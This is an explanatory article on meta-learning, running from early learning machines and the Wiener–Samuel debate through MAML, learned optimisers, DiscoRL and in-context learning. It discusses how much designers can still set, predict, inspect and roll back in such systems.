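# Meta-learning: systems that learn how to learn, and what their designers still control

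## From programmed responses to learning how to learn

Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which a system's way of learning improves with experience, so that it learns later tasks faster or with less data. Unlike an ordinary learning program, which gets better at one job, a meta-learning program gets better at learning new ones. After practice on many small problems, it may need only a handful of examples for the next. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1980s, and meta-learning systems now range from image classifiers with a trained starting point to software agents that revise their own instructions and code.

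The engineers of a meta-learning system directly decide less of its final behaviour than the engineers of an ordinary program do. How much less depends on which parts of the learning process they leave unspecified. This is easiest to see in small machines.

### A thermostat, a spam filter and a trained learner

A thermostat compares the room temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. An engineer chose that response in full. The device never generalises, so it has no inductive bias (the assumptions that make a learner prefer one generalisation over another when the data allow both). It also has no update rule, a procedure that turns experience into a change in the learner, so it responds the same way after ten winters as it did on the first evening. It therefore does not meet Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of learning, under which a program learns if its performance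 on a class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition.

A spam filter meets the definition. Suppose a simple one stores a number, called a weight, for each word. To judge a message, it adds up the weights of the words in it and converts the sum into a probability of spam, with a sum of zero giving 50%. All weights start at zero. The first message contains the words "prize" and "claim", and the user marks it as spam. The engineer has defined a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the right answer, and calculus gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. The filter moves the weights of both words slightly in that direction, say from 0 to 0.05, and now gives the same message a probability of about 52.5%. Repeating such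 steps thousands of times is called gradient descent. Engineers train large neural networks in the same way, but these networks have up to billions of weights, none of which belongs to a particular word.

The filter learned to count "prize" against a message from labelled mail rather than from a rule written by an engineer. The engineer chose the inductive bias: each word counts separately, word order is irrelevant, and an unfamiliar word is neutral. The engineer also chose the update rule, including the step size. Neither the bias nor the rule changes, however much mail arrives. To check whether the filter has learned anything beyond its training messages, the engineer tests it on held-out messages, which were not used in training.

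Often nobody can supply the right answer for each case, and reinforcement learning doesn't require it. Instead, an agent acts, observes the new state of its surroundings and receives a reward, a number that scores how things went. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which the car earns one point for reaching the finish and nothing before it. Later points are worth less than early ones, so a faster finish earns a higher reward. The reward doesn't describe how to take a corner, so the agent has to learn that by trying, but the engineer still wrote the reward and the rule by which rewards change the weights.

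Hoppmann and Scholz's main illustration of meta-learning uses animal pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way on cats and dogs may tell them apart very well, but its test score doesn't show whether it could tell cats from horses. If there are many species but only ten pictures of each, eight for training and one each for validation and testing, there is too little data to train a network properly on any one pair. But every pair calls for finding the animal in the picture and then comparing noses, ears and silhouettes, and a system can learn these shared steps from all the pairs together.

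Training then runs in two loops. The outer loop draws a task, say cats against horses, from the task distribution, which is the range of tasks in training together with their frequencies. The inner loop starts from a shared set of numbers, written φ, and adapts to the task on its few labelled pictures. The adapted classifier then has to sort other pictures of the same two species. The outer loop collects the losses on those pictures from a batch of tasks, changes φ so as to lower them, and draws new tasks. At the end the engineers freeze φ and repeat the inner loop on classification problems that they had kept out of training altogether. Written as one nested problem:

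$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_T\big(\theta'_T(\varphi),\,X_T^{\text{test}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(T)$ is the task distribution, $\theta'_T(\varphi)$ stands for the weights at which the inner loop arrives on task $T$ when it starts from φ, $X_T^{\text{test}}$ is the set of pictures kept back from the inner loop, and $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the loss on that task. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tasks. In words: choose φ so that the learner does well on average *after* it has learned. Nothing in the formula requires φ to be any good at cats and horses beforehand. (Hoppmann and Scholz write the formula with the best possible weights for each task, and add that these are a theoretical device. A real inner loop takes a few steps and stops.)

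The inner loop learned the response to cats and horses from a few pictures. The inductive bias came from the outer loop, which is new. Nobody wrote down that ears matter more than the colour of the grass. In the simplest designs the engineer fixes the inner loop's update rule as gradient descent, while in others the outer loop trains that rule as well. At this stage, the engineer always chooses the outer loop's rule, its loss and the task distribution. Through the task distribution, the engineer can build in a bias without deciding to. If every species in the training pictures stands on its own kind of ground, the outer loop will tend to produce a learner that quickly picks up on backgrounds.

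### Three levels of change

Pu and colleagues classify learning systems by the highest of three levels at which they change. The lowest level is the policy, *h*, which is what the system does when given a task. The second is the inductive bias, *B*, which governs how the policy changes. They use the term broadly to include the starting weights, the training objective (the score that training optimises), the rules for selecting data and the optimisation procedure. An inner loop's update rule therefore belongs to *B*. The third level is the bias update function, *U*, which revises *B*.

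In ordinary machine learning and standard reinforcement learning, experience changes *h* while a person fixes *B*. Meta-learning changes *B* as well. In the animal classifier, φ is part of *B*, and the outer loop serves as *U*. The outer loop stays as its designers wrote it. Pu and colleagues classify AutoML, the automated search for a suitable algorithm and its settings, the same way because its search procedure does not change either. They use "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that also revise *U* and then use the revised version.

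The scheme carries over to agents built on language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that builds its instructions, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. In Pu and colleagues' example, a coding agent keeps submitting patches it has not tested. The agent could add a line to its own instructions telling it to run the tests first, which would change *h* because the line affects how it does the job. Or it could change the rule that picks examples for its next round of training, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. This would change *B*, since the rule affects what later versions will learn. Both are self-updates, lasting changes that a system makes to its own weights or harness. An acceptance test, such as a trial on held-out coding problems,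 determines whether either change stays.

The levels describe roles, and one piece of text can have two. A prompt that guides the agent's work and also steers the selection of its training examples belongs to both *h* and *B*, so an engineer who edits it to change the agent's work may also change which examples are selected. In their comparison, Pu and colleagues mark the bias in meta-learning as revised "autonomously", an entry I would read with some care.

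That is true of the mechanics, since no one edits φ. But people chose the tasks that shaped φ, and that choice greatly influenced the result.

### Control and autonomy

A designer's control over a system consists of being able to set its behavior in advance, predict that behavior, inspect how it comes about, and reverse it. Pu and colleagues define human control as the practical means to inspect, redirect, interrupt or correct a system, all of which happen once the system is running. Designers set and predict behavior before then, and learning affects these two abilities first.

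The engineer of a thermostat can set its behavior, predict it, inspect it and reverse it. The engineer of a spam filter sets the bias and supplies the mail, but no longer sets each verdict. The error rate on held-out mail is a good guide to next week's error rate, but a poor guide to how the filter will classify any single message. The filter is still easy to inspect, because a person can read down the list of words and see how much each one counts toward the verdict. The engineer can reverse a bad week of training by reloading the old weights.

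Engineers can restore an earlier φ for the animal classifier as easily as an earlier spam filter, although copies that have already adapted from the bad version need restoring too. Their other forms of control are weaker. They now work a step further back, by setting the task distribution and the outer loss. They can predict how the classifier will perform on average on tasks that resemble the training tasks, but its response to any one task depends on examples that a user may supply long after the engineers have finished. Inspection is weakened most, because the numbers in φ are unlabeled and don't contain a verdict on cats or horses, only a starting point for learning one quickly. Inspection is harder still with in-context learning, where a network adapts to examples in its current input and there are no changed weights to compare.

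Autonomy is a separate matter, and the word doesn't have its everyday meaning here. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts, the information it receives through its sensors or other inputs. A thermostat can run unattended for decades and has no autonomy in this sense, because the engineer determined everything it does with its percepts. The spam filter has some autonomy, and a meta-trained learner has more, since even its assumptions about how to generalise come largely from experience. Greater autonomy of this kind reduces what a designer sets in advance, but not necessarily the designer's power to reverse changes. A laboratory may give a learner almost no prior knowledge and still keep every earlier version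 on a disk.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

People argued about what designers control long before anyone built a meta-learning system. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that existed only as a design, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. On that view, the designer sets everything, and the other parts of control follow.

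Alan Turing gave his first answer in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society on his Automatic Computing Engine. A chronology in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists it as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. According to FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation*, Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and expected its instructions to end up "altered beyond recognition", much as a pupil improves on what a tutor taught. He also wanted the user to be aware at all times of what the machine was doing, which is hard to achieve when its instructions change that much.

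In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered Lovelace by name. He allowed that her evidence gave her no reason to credit the Engine with originality, but argued that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that was original. He traced the claim that machines never surprise anyone to the false assumption that whoever knows a fact at once knows all its consequences. He had a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. The program learned nothing and Turing could read every line of it, yet he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number.

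Turing then proposed to build a child machine and educate it, partly to save labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might program an adult mind by hand. The child machine would learn partly from rewards, which make the events just before them more likely to recur, and punishments, which make them less likely. Turing noted that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he added a language for giving orders. He also did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would run an outer loop of teaching a machine, seeing how well it learned, changing the design and trying again. Turing compared this process to mutation and natural selection.

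Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules describe completely how it will react whatever happens to it. He replied that the rules that change are more modest and only temporarily valid, and pointed to the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In Pu and colleagues' terms, *h* can change under a fixed *B*, and *B* under a fixed *U*. Learning would make the machine harder to inspect. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour, whereas someone doing an ordinary computation aims at a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

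Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He based his case on programs that played checkers. The simplest kind gave fixed numerical weights to features of the board, such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program occasionally stopped to review past games and work out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Its maker still fixed the list of features, but Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it played markedly better than the person who had programmed it.

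Much of Wiener's argument was about time. He granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished the job, when criticism is of no use. An off switch doesn't solve this by itself, because the operator also needs to know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand without signals about where the limbs are. He also ranked machines by how they learn. Those with a rigid policy were the lowest type, engineers were beginning to build a second type whose policy improved with learning, and he saw no particular limit to how many further levels they might add.

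Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, malfunctions aside, produces only what someone has put into it. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that followed from these by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel had not changed his mind years later, when he commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He praised that paper as level-headed but regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

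Samuel had a good case about where a program's behavior comes from. The weights in a checkers program do follow from its rules and its record of games, just as φ follows from an outer loop and its tasks. Wiener could accept all of that without weakening his own claim, which was about what the maker can foresee and whether anyone can intervene in time. A programmer who fully understands the update rule may still be unable to predict the weights without running it. Each further level of learning adds steps between what a person wrote and what the machine does, so Samuel's reply, even where it remains true, becomes less reassuring.

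Neither man was discussing a machine whose learning procedure improved. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Samuel's program and the other early learners kept their learning algorithms fixed. It dates the change to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis, in which an evolutionary process searches over learning procedures as well as solutions. Schmidhuber co-wrote the survey, which may colour its emphasis, but histories of the field often start with his thesis. In 1991 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote the rule by which connections in a network change as a formula with adjustable numbers, so that training could set the rule too. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt gathered the scattered work in a 1998 edited book, *Learning to Learn*. By their definition, which extends the ordinary definition of learning, an algorithm learns to learn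 if its performance at each task improves both with experience and with the number of tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz write that the field revived when deep learning brought much larger datasets and far more computing power.

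## Learned starting points and learned update rules

The engineers of the animal classifier used training to set the starting weights, φ, and fixed the rest of the inner loop themselves. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the standard method for finding such a φ. It is called "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Other researchers use the outer loop to train the update rule as well. In reinforcement learning, one such rule has scored higher than human-designed rules on a standard set of games.

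### MAML, step by step

MAML runs the same two loops as the animal classifier, and its inner loop can be as short as a single gradient step from φ on task *T*:

$$\theta'_T = \varphi - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_T(\varphi)$$

Here α is the inner step size and ∇ stands for the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The outer loop then takes a gradient step of its own, with step size β, on the summed loss at the adapted weights, $\theta'_T$:

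$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \beta\,\nabla_{\varphi} \sum_T \mathcal{L}_T(\theta'_T)$$

The outer update changes φ, but the loss it lowers is evaluated at the adapted weights, $\theta'_T$. The outer gradient therefore depends on how a small change in φ shifts the adapted weights and how that shift changes the loss. Because the inner step already contains a gradient, differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope changes.

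A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show the effect. Suppose there are two tasks, each with the loss c(θ − a)²/2, where a is the best value of θ and c sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. Task A has c = 1 and a = 0, task B has c = 4 and a = 10, and the inner step size is 0.2.

Ordinary joint training looks for the weight with the lowest summed loss before any adaptation. Task B's loss is steeper, so that weight is nearer to 10, at θ = 8, where the two slopes cancel.

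MAML is designed to find the starting weight that gives the lowest summed loss after one gradient step on each task. A step covers 20% of the distance to the best value on task A and 80% on task B. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance, the step leaves 64% of the loss on A and only 4% on B. A bad start therefore leaves much more loss on A than on B, and the best compromise is θ = 2.

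| Start | Summed loss before adapting | Task A after one step | Task B after one step | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, θ = 8 | 40 | θ = 6.4, loss 20.48 | θ = 9.6, loss 0.32 | 20.8 |
| MAML, θ = 2 | 130 | θ = 1.6, loss 1.28 | θ = 8.4, loss 5.12 | 6.4 |

Before adaptation, the MAML start has 3.25 times the loss of the joint start, but after one step the ratio is exactly reversed. Anyone who compared the two models before adapting them would have picked the wrong one. MAML's objective doesn't include the loss before the step, so a model's behaviour before adaptation is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

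The ranking also depends on the user adapting the model as its designer assumed. If the user takes a step of size 0.05 instead of 0.2, the summed loss after one step is about 34 from the joint start and 84 from the MAML start, so joint training does better. If the designer had meta-trained with a step size of 0.25, one step would solve task B from any starting point, and MAML would have settled at θ = 0. Changing the step size used in meta-training can therefore move the learned starting point across most of its range.

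Finn and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. In one experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the network had to adapt to it from as few as five points. A network trained jointly on all the waves could not adapt without badly overfitting those points, because its training data had paired the same input with contradictory outputs. The MAML network, given points from only one half of the range, could infer the other half. It also kept improving with further steps, although it had been trained only to perform well after the first.

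On MiniImagenet, a standard test with small photographs, the networks had to sort images into five unfamiliar classes after seeing one example of each. MAML classified 48.7% of images correctly, compared with 28.9% for the fine-tuning baseline and 20% for guessing. In some simulated running tasks, starting from joint training was worse than starting from random weights.

When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives, the score on that test fell only to 48.1%, and the computation ran about a third faster. They suspect that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, so most of the second derivatives are close to zero. This is not true of the two-task example, where the curvatures are 1 and 4. Training without the second derivatives there ends at θ = 5, with a loss of 10 after the step instead of 6.4.

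A designer who uses MAML doesn't choose the starting weights but still chooses the inner update rule. An engineer who has the starting weights, the examples and the step size can recompute any change the learner made and trace it to the examples that caused it.

### Networks that output the weight change

A learned optimiser replaces that update rule with a neural network. Gradient descent computes the next weights as θ − αg, where g is the gradient. A learned optimiser computes them as

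$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U(g_t, s_t;\, \psi)$$

where *U* is a small network, ψ stands for its own weights, and $s_t$ covers whatever else it receives, such as running averages of past gradients. The inner loop uses *U* to train some other network. The outer loop adjusts ψ so that such training goes well.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) traces the search for simple symbolic update rules to the 1990s. For the modern neural version, it cites Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, who in 2016 used a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Their network applied the same computation to each weight separately, so a rule learned on small networks can train networks of other sizes.

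*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled the idea up at Google. A tiny network with four units per hidden layer computes the change to each weight of the model being trained. A larger recurrent network, with one copy for each block of the model's weights, sets the tiny networks' own weights. The larger network receives the training loss and the fraction of training completed, among other inputs, so the rule can act differently early and late in a run. Meta-training took about four weeks on thousands of TPUs, Google's AI chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total.

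Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam, the usual hand-designed optimiser, which scales each weight's step by running averages of its gradients. Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 tasks in the researchers' own benchmark. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them.

The outer loop scored VeLO only by the loss at the end of training, so partway through a run the loss may stall or, in extreme cases, rise. An engineer using gradient descent would normally suspect a fault and stop the run if the loss rose for long. With VeLO, a rising loss is a less reliable sign of a fault, because the same curve may lead to a lower final loss.

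Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four larger workloads against five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings, and found it neither consistently better nor consistently faster. They also disputed the claim that it needs no tuning, since the user has to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the run will last. On one workload it reached the target training loss in time only when they told it the run would last 75% of the step budget, and on another only when they gave it the full budget. Four workloads are a small sample, and VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of them. But Metz and colleagues had justified the compute used for meta-training by what VeLO would save on other people's problems, and many of the tasks behind their headline figures resembled its training tasks.

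Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that VeLO also failed to carry over to models with more than 600 million weights. They meta-trained a far simpler rule in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, using images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The rule then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than any model in its meta-training, and remained stable throughout.

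Much of this came from learning less of the update rule. Celo2's network outputs an update, a fixed formula rescales it to a standard size, and the user sets the step size. The group's earlier rule also used a learned step-size schedule, and it did not generalize to large tasks. The designers took the schedule out of the outer loop, and the resulting rule behaves predictably over a much wider range of tasks.

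Huang, Thérien and colleagues then improved how such rules are meta-trained in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026). A learned optimiser tends to go wrong late in a run, after small errors have accumulated, but meta-training that always begins from random weights spends most of its effort on the early steps. Huang and colleagues therefore save the state of a run at its lowest loss and begin some later runs from there. They also train the learned rule to imitate a hand-designed optimiser at first, then phase out the imitation as meta-training proceeds.

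With this training, Celo2's rule beat AdamW, a refinement of Adam, on every task tested. It also beat Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. But Muon had the lowest loss on the largest model tested, with 1.3 billion weights. Muon was also the optimiser that had worked best as the teacher.

### A reinforcement-learning rule discovered by machine

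In reinforcement learning, an update rule has to specify more, because nobody supplies the right answers. DQN, a well-known hand-designed rule, trains an agent to predict how much reward will follow each action. Each update moves a prediction towards the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next state. People chose both what the prediction means and what it should move towards.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proposed leaving both choices to meta-learning. Its first author, Junhyuk Oh, and a team at Google DeepMind later did so on a far larger scale with a method called DiscoRL, published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

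A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, together with two sets of predictions that have no assigned meaning. One depends on the current observation, the other on the observation and an action. A second network, the meta-network, is the update rule. It reads a short stretch of the agent's experience from the end backwards, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. For each moment it then produces targets: what the policy should have been, and what the two sets of predictions should have been. The agent's weights change by gradient descent so that its outputs move towards these targets:

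$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{o\,\in\,\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D\big(\hat{o},\, o_\theta\big) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}\Big]$$

The sum runs over the policy, π, and the two sets of free predictions, *y* and *z*. A hat marks the target for an output, and *D* measures how far the output is from its target. The last term covers two ordinary predictions that the designers defined, one of which is the value of each action.

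At first the meta-network has random weights, so its targets are useless. The outer loop runs a large population of agents, each in its own game and all under the same meta-network, and improves the meta-network's weights, η, by

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big]$$

where *J* is the reward that agents go on to collect. The logic is that of MAML's outer step. The first factor traces how a change in the rule would have altered the agents' weights over a window of updates, and the second how that alteration would have changed their reward. Afterwards the researchers freeze η and use the rule to train new agents from scratch.

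They produced two rules this way. They trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games. For Disco103 they added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, gives these figures:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
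| Computing | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | similar |
| ProcGen | above published methods, without training on it | higher, after training on it |
| Crafter, a survival game (unseen) | competitive | human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game (unseen) | third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | higher |

The Atari figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. On the benchmark's usual scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player. No published hand-designed rule had scored as high. Disco57 was learned from those same 57 games, so its results on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack are better evidence that the rule works well in general. Those benchmarks have very different screens and available actions, and on NetHack the agents had no hand-made subtasks. Disco103 also came close to the best known result on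 Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

The best version of Disco57 emerged after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary full-length experiments on each. That is modest compared with decades of research by hand, but it still totals about 34 billion steps and more than 65,000 core-hours.

An outside test had more mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN on six tasks, for 4 million steps each. Disco103 scored higher on two Atari games, Qbert (874 points against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389). DQN did better on the other four tasks, in some cases clearly. On Breakout, it averaged 9.2 points against Disco103's 1.6. Gaspard's agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they had much smaller networks and much less training than those in the *Nature* article. The result doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues,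 but their rule's lead seems to depend on conditions like the ones they used.

### What the designers still set, and what they can read

Disco103 was learned, but people decided a good deal about it. They chose reward as the outer objective, and someone wrote the reward for each game. They also picked the games and fixed the form of the rule: an agent with free predictions, a network that emits targets, a measure of distance, and gradient descent towards the targets. The outer loop is very flexible within this form but cannot leave it, so no amount of computing would let DiscoRL find a better way of learning that does not consist of moving outputs towards targets.

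The choice of games may be the easiest of these to automate. Gaspard replaced the games with sixteen artificial ones, whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks, and meta-trained a new rule on them. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, though DQN outperformed it on most of them. A person still designed the family of random games and the filter that selected the sixteen.

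The biggest drawback of a learned update rule is that it is harder to inspect. When DQN raises its estimate for an action, an engineer can point to the reward and the next state's value that produced the change. When Disco103 does the same, the engineer can say only that a recurrent network produced the target. Oh and colleagues examined the free predictions and found that they carry information about large rewards in the near future and about how undecided the agent's policy will soon be. According to the *Paper Notes*, these predictions also draw on different parts of the screen from those that drive the policy. Altering later predictions strongly changes the current targets, so the rule has learned to bootstrap, which means using later predictions to correct earlier ones. DQN also bootstraps, but because its designers built that in.

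These findings describe what information the signals carry in general, but they do not explain why the target for an action in a particular update was 0.7 rather than 0.4.

A formula short enough to read would help. Researchers obtained one for a narrower rule by letting a network learn a single term of a hand-designed rule, studying what it had learned, and writing down a closed formula that also performed well. This is unlikely to work for DiscoRL, whose meta-network is recurrent and has many inputs. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways of producing such rules and reports that symbolic forms scale badly to rules with either property.

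Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, studied the rule from the outside, by placing a Disco103 learner beside a partner that was also learning. In short navigation runs the team's score rose by 1.07. When they put the trained learner back with its original, untrained partner, the pair scored 0.12 below where it had begun. The learner had got slightly worse on its own, and the team's progress had hidden it. (With eight times as much training, Disco103 did improve with unfamiliar partners, and by more than a standard hand-designed method.)

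Luo and Li attribute part of the trouble to the fact that the rule does not account for how its own updates will change what the partner learns next. This is plausible for a rule that was developed on single-player games. They also report that the free predictions drift towards a uniform distribution over 600 bins, with an entropy of 8.485 nats. However, the entropy of a single distribution over 600 bins cannot exceed about 6.4 nats, so that part of the diagnosis needs checking.

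An engineer can repeat or undo an update even if no one can explain it. Oh and colleagues made the whole discovery process deterministic and able to resume from saved states, so they can rerun any part of it exactly, and they released Disco103's weights for others to use. But Luo and Li point out that freezing the rule's weights does not freeze the learner's policy, its store of past experience, its optimiser's running averages or the internal state that the rule carries from one update to the next. A full rollback has to restore all of these as well as the rule.

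## Learning inside a network whose weights are frozen

A classifier that starts from MAML's φ and an agent that uses Disco103 both learn a new task by changing their weights. In 2016 two research groups built agents that learn a new task while their weights stay fixed. The network's activity changes instead, meaning the numbers it computes and passes along as it runs.

Both groups used recurrent networks. At each step *t*, such a network combines its current input, $x_t$, with a hidden state, $s_{t-1}$, left over from the step before. From these it computes an output, $y_t$, and a new hidden state:

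$$y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

The weights, *w*, are the same at every step, but the same input can still lead to a different output because the hidden state depends on everything that came before. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used this to train networks that could learn new functions from examples without changing their weights. At each step, they gave the network the correct answer to the previous step. The 2016 groups, which worked on reinforcement learning, gave it the reward instead.

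### What goes in and what gets cleared

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent to find a target in small simulated mazes, with two attempts at each maze. At every step, the agent's network received the current view, the agent's last action, the reward for that action, and a flag marking the end of an attempt. The network's hidden state carried over from the first attempt to the second, and the program cleared it when a new maze began.

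| | Next step | Second attempt, same maze | New maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and target | same | same | new |
| Hidden state | updated | carried over | cleared |
| Weights, after training | same | same | same |

The outer loop was an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over both attempts. Training therefore favoured weights that made the network store the target's position in its hidden state, since this increased the reward on the second attempt. On 1,000 separately generated mazes, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and second attempts 39.1. The agent occasionally lost track of the target and had to search for it again.

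Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind used nearly the same scheme in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), except that each task was one continuous run. They tested it on bandit tasks, in which a player faces a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates and has to divide a limited number of pulls between finding the best arm and using it. When they left the reward out of its input, the network scored at chance on every bandit task, because it had nothing to learn from once its weights were fixed.

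### A procedure unlike the one that trained it

Duan and colleagues compared their agent with the Gittins index, a method mathematicians derived for bandit problems. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the agent averaged 83.5 points, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 points, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched that method's score, so the network could carry out a better procedure than the one the outer loop had found.

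In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one of ten arms gave 5 points and the others gave 1. An eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but the exact amount encoded which arm gave 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, which on average earned 0.85 points less than guessing, and then went straight to the best arm. Two standard bandit methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, could not use the clue. In another task, the reward rates changed rarely in some runs and often in others. The agent's choices fitted a higher learning rate in the runs with frequent changes, although nobody had programmed that adjustment.

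So the procedure in the activity can be quite unlike the algorithm that trained the weights. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the inner loop may have its own learning rate, its own way of updating, and inductive biases that the outer loop lacks. (Whether it also has its own goal is a separate question.)

It is also hard to predict whether a given training run will produce the procedure. Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 experiment in which monkeys had to work out which of two unfamiliar objects hid food. The successful agents guessed once and chose correctly from the second trial on, even with pictures that had never appeared in training. But with the best network and settings, only 43% of runs reached that level, even though the runs differed only in their random seeds.

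### Learning from the text in the input

Duan and Wang chose a family of tasks and cleared the hidden state between them. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues argue that an inner loop can also arise without either step. If a network with a finite number of memory states reads an endless stream from a single source, it must return to at least one of those states again and again. The stretches of data between visits to that state all start from the same memory but at different points in the source, so each stretch amounts to a fresh task. Ordinary training on the stream then works as an outer loop. Ortega and colleagues call this spontaneous meta-learning, and warn that designers cannot easily control what a system learns by it.

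Language models train on something close to such a stream. Their outer loop rewards predicting the next piece of text well across a vast number of documents. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and showed in-context learning at scale. A user puts some solved examples of a task into the input, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case, and the model completes the pattern. If the examples pair "happy" with "positive" and "sad" with "negative", a capable model labels "blue" as negative. If they pair "green" with "cool" and "yellow" with "warm", the same model, with its weights unchanged, labels "blue" as cool.

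GPT-3 is a transformer. It keeps intermediate results for every word in the input, rather than compressing them into one hidden state, and uses an operation called attention to draw on all of them when computing the next word. Starting again with an empty input removes whatever the model learned from the previous one.

On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. That gain was modest, but across 42 benchmarks combined, scores with examples rose faster with model size than scores without them. The largest model still did poorly on some tasks, even with examples.

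Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers once had to build in with special training schemes, and that without precise measures it is hard to say how much of this is genuine meta-learning. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) offers one such measure, in which GPT-3 receives several small learning problems in a row within a single input. GPT-3 learned the last problem better than the first, apparently because its expectations had shifted towards the problems' statistics. In Pu and colleagues' terms, *h* changed within each problem and *B* changed from one problem to the next, while the weights stayed frozen.

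### The training tasks as a prior

For an ideal case, Ortega and colleagues can state exactly what a network with memory learns to do. Suppose the outer loop picks a coin with some bias θ (its chance of landing heads), tosses it several times, and trains the network to predict each toss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. The network never receives θ. Among all the training sequences that open with the same tosses, some continue with heads and some with tails, and the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share that continue with heads. On average that share is

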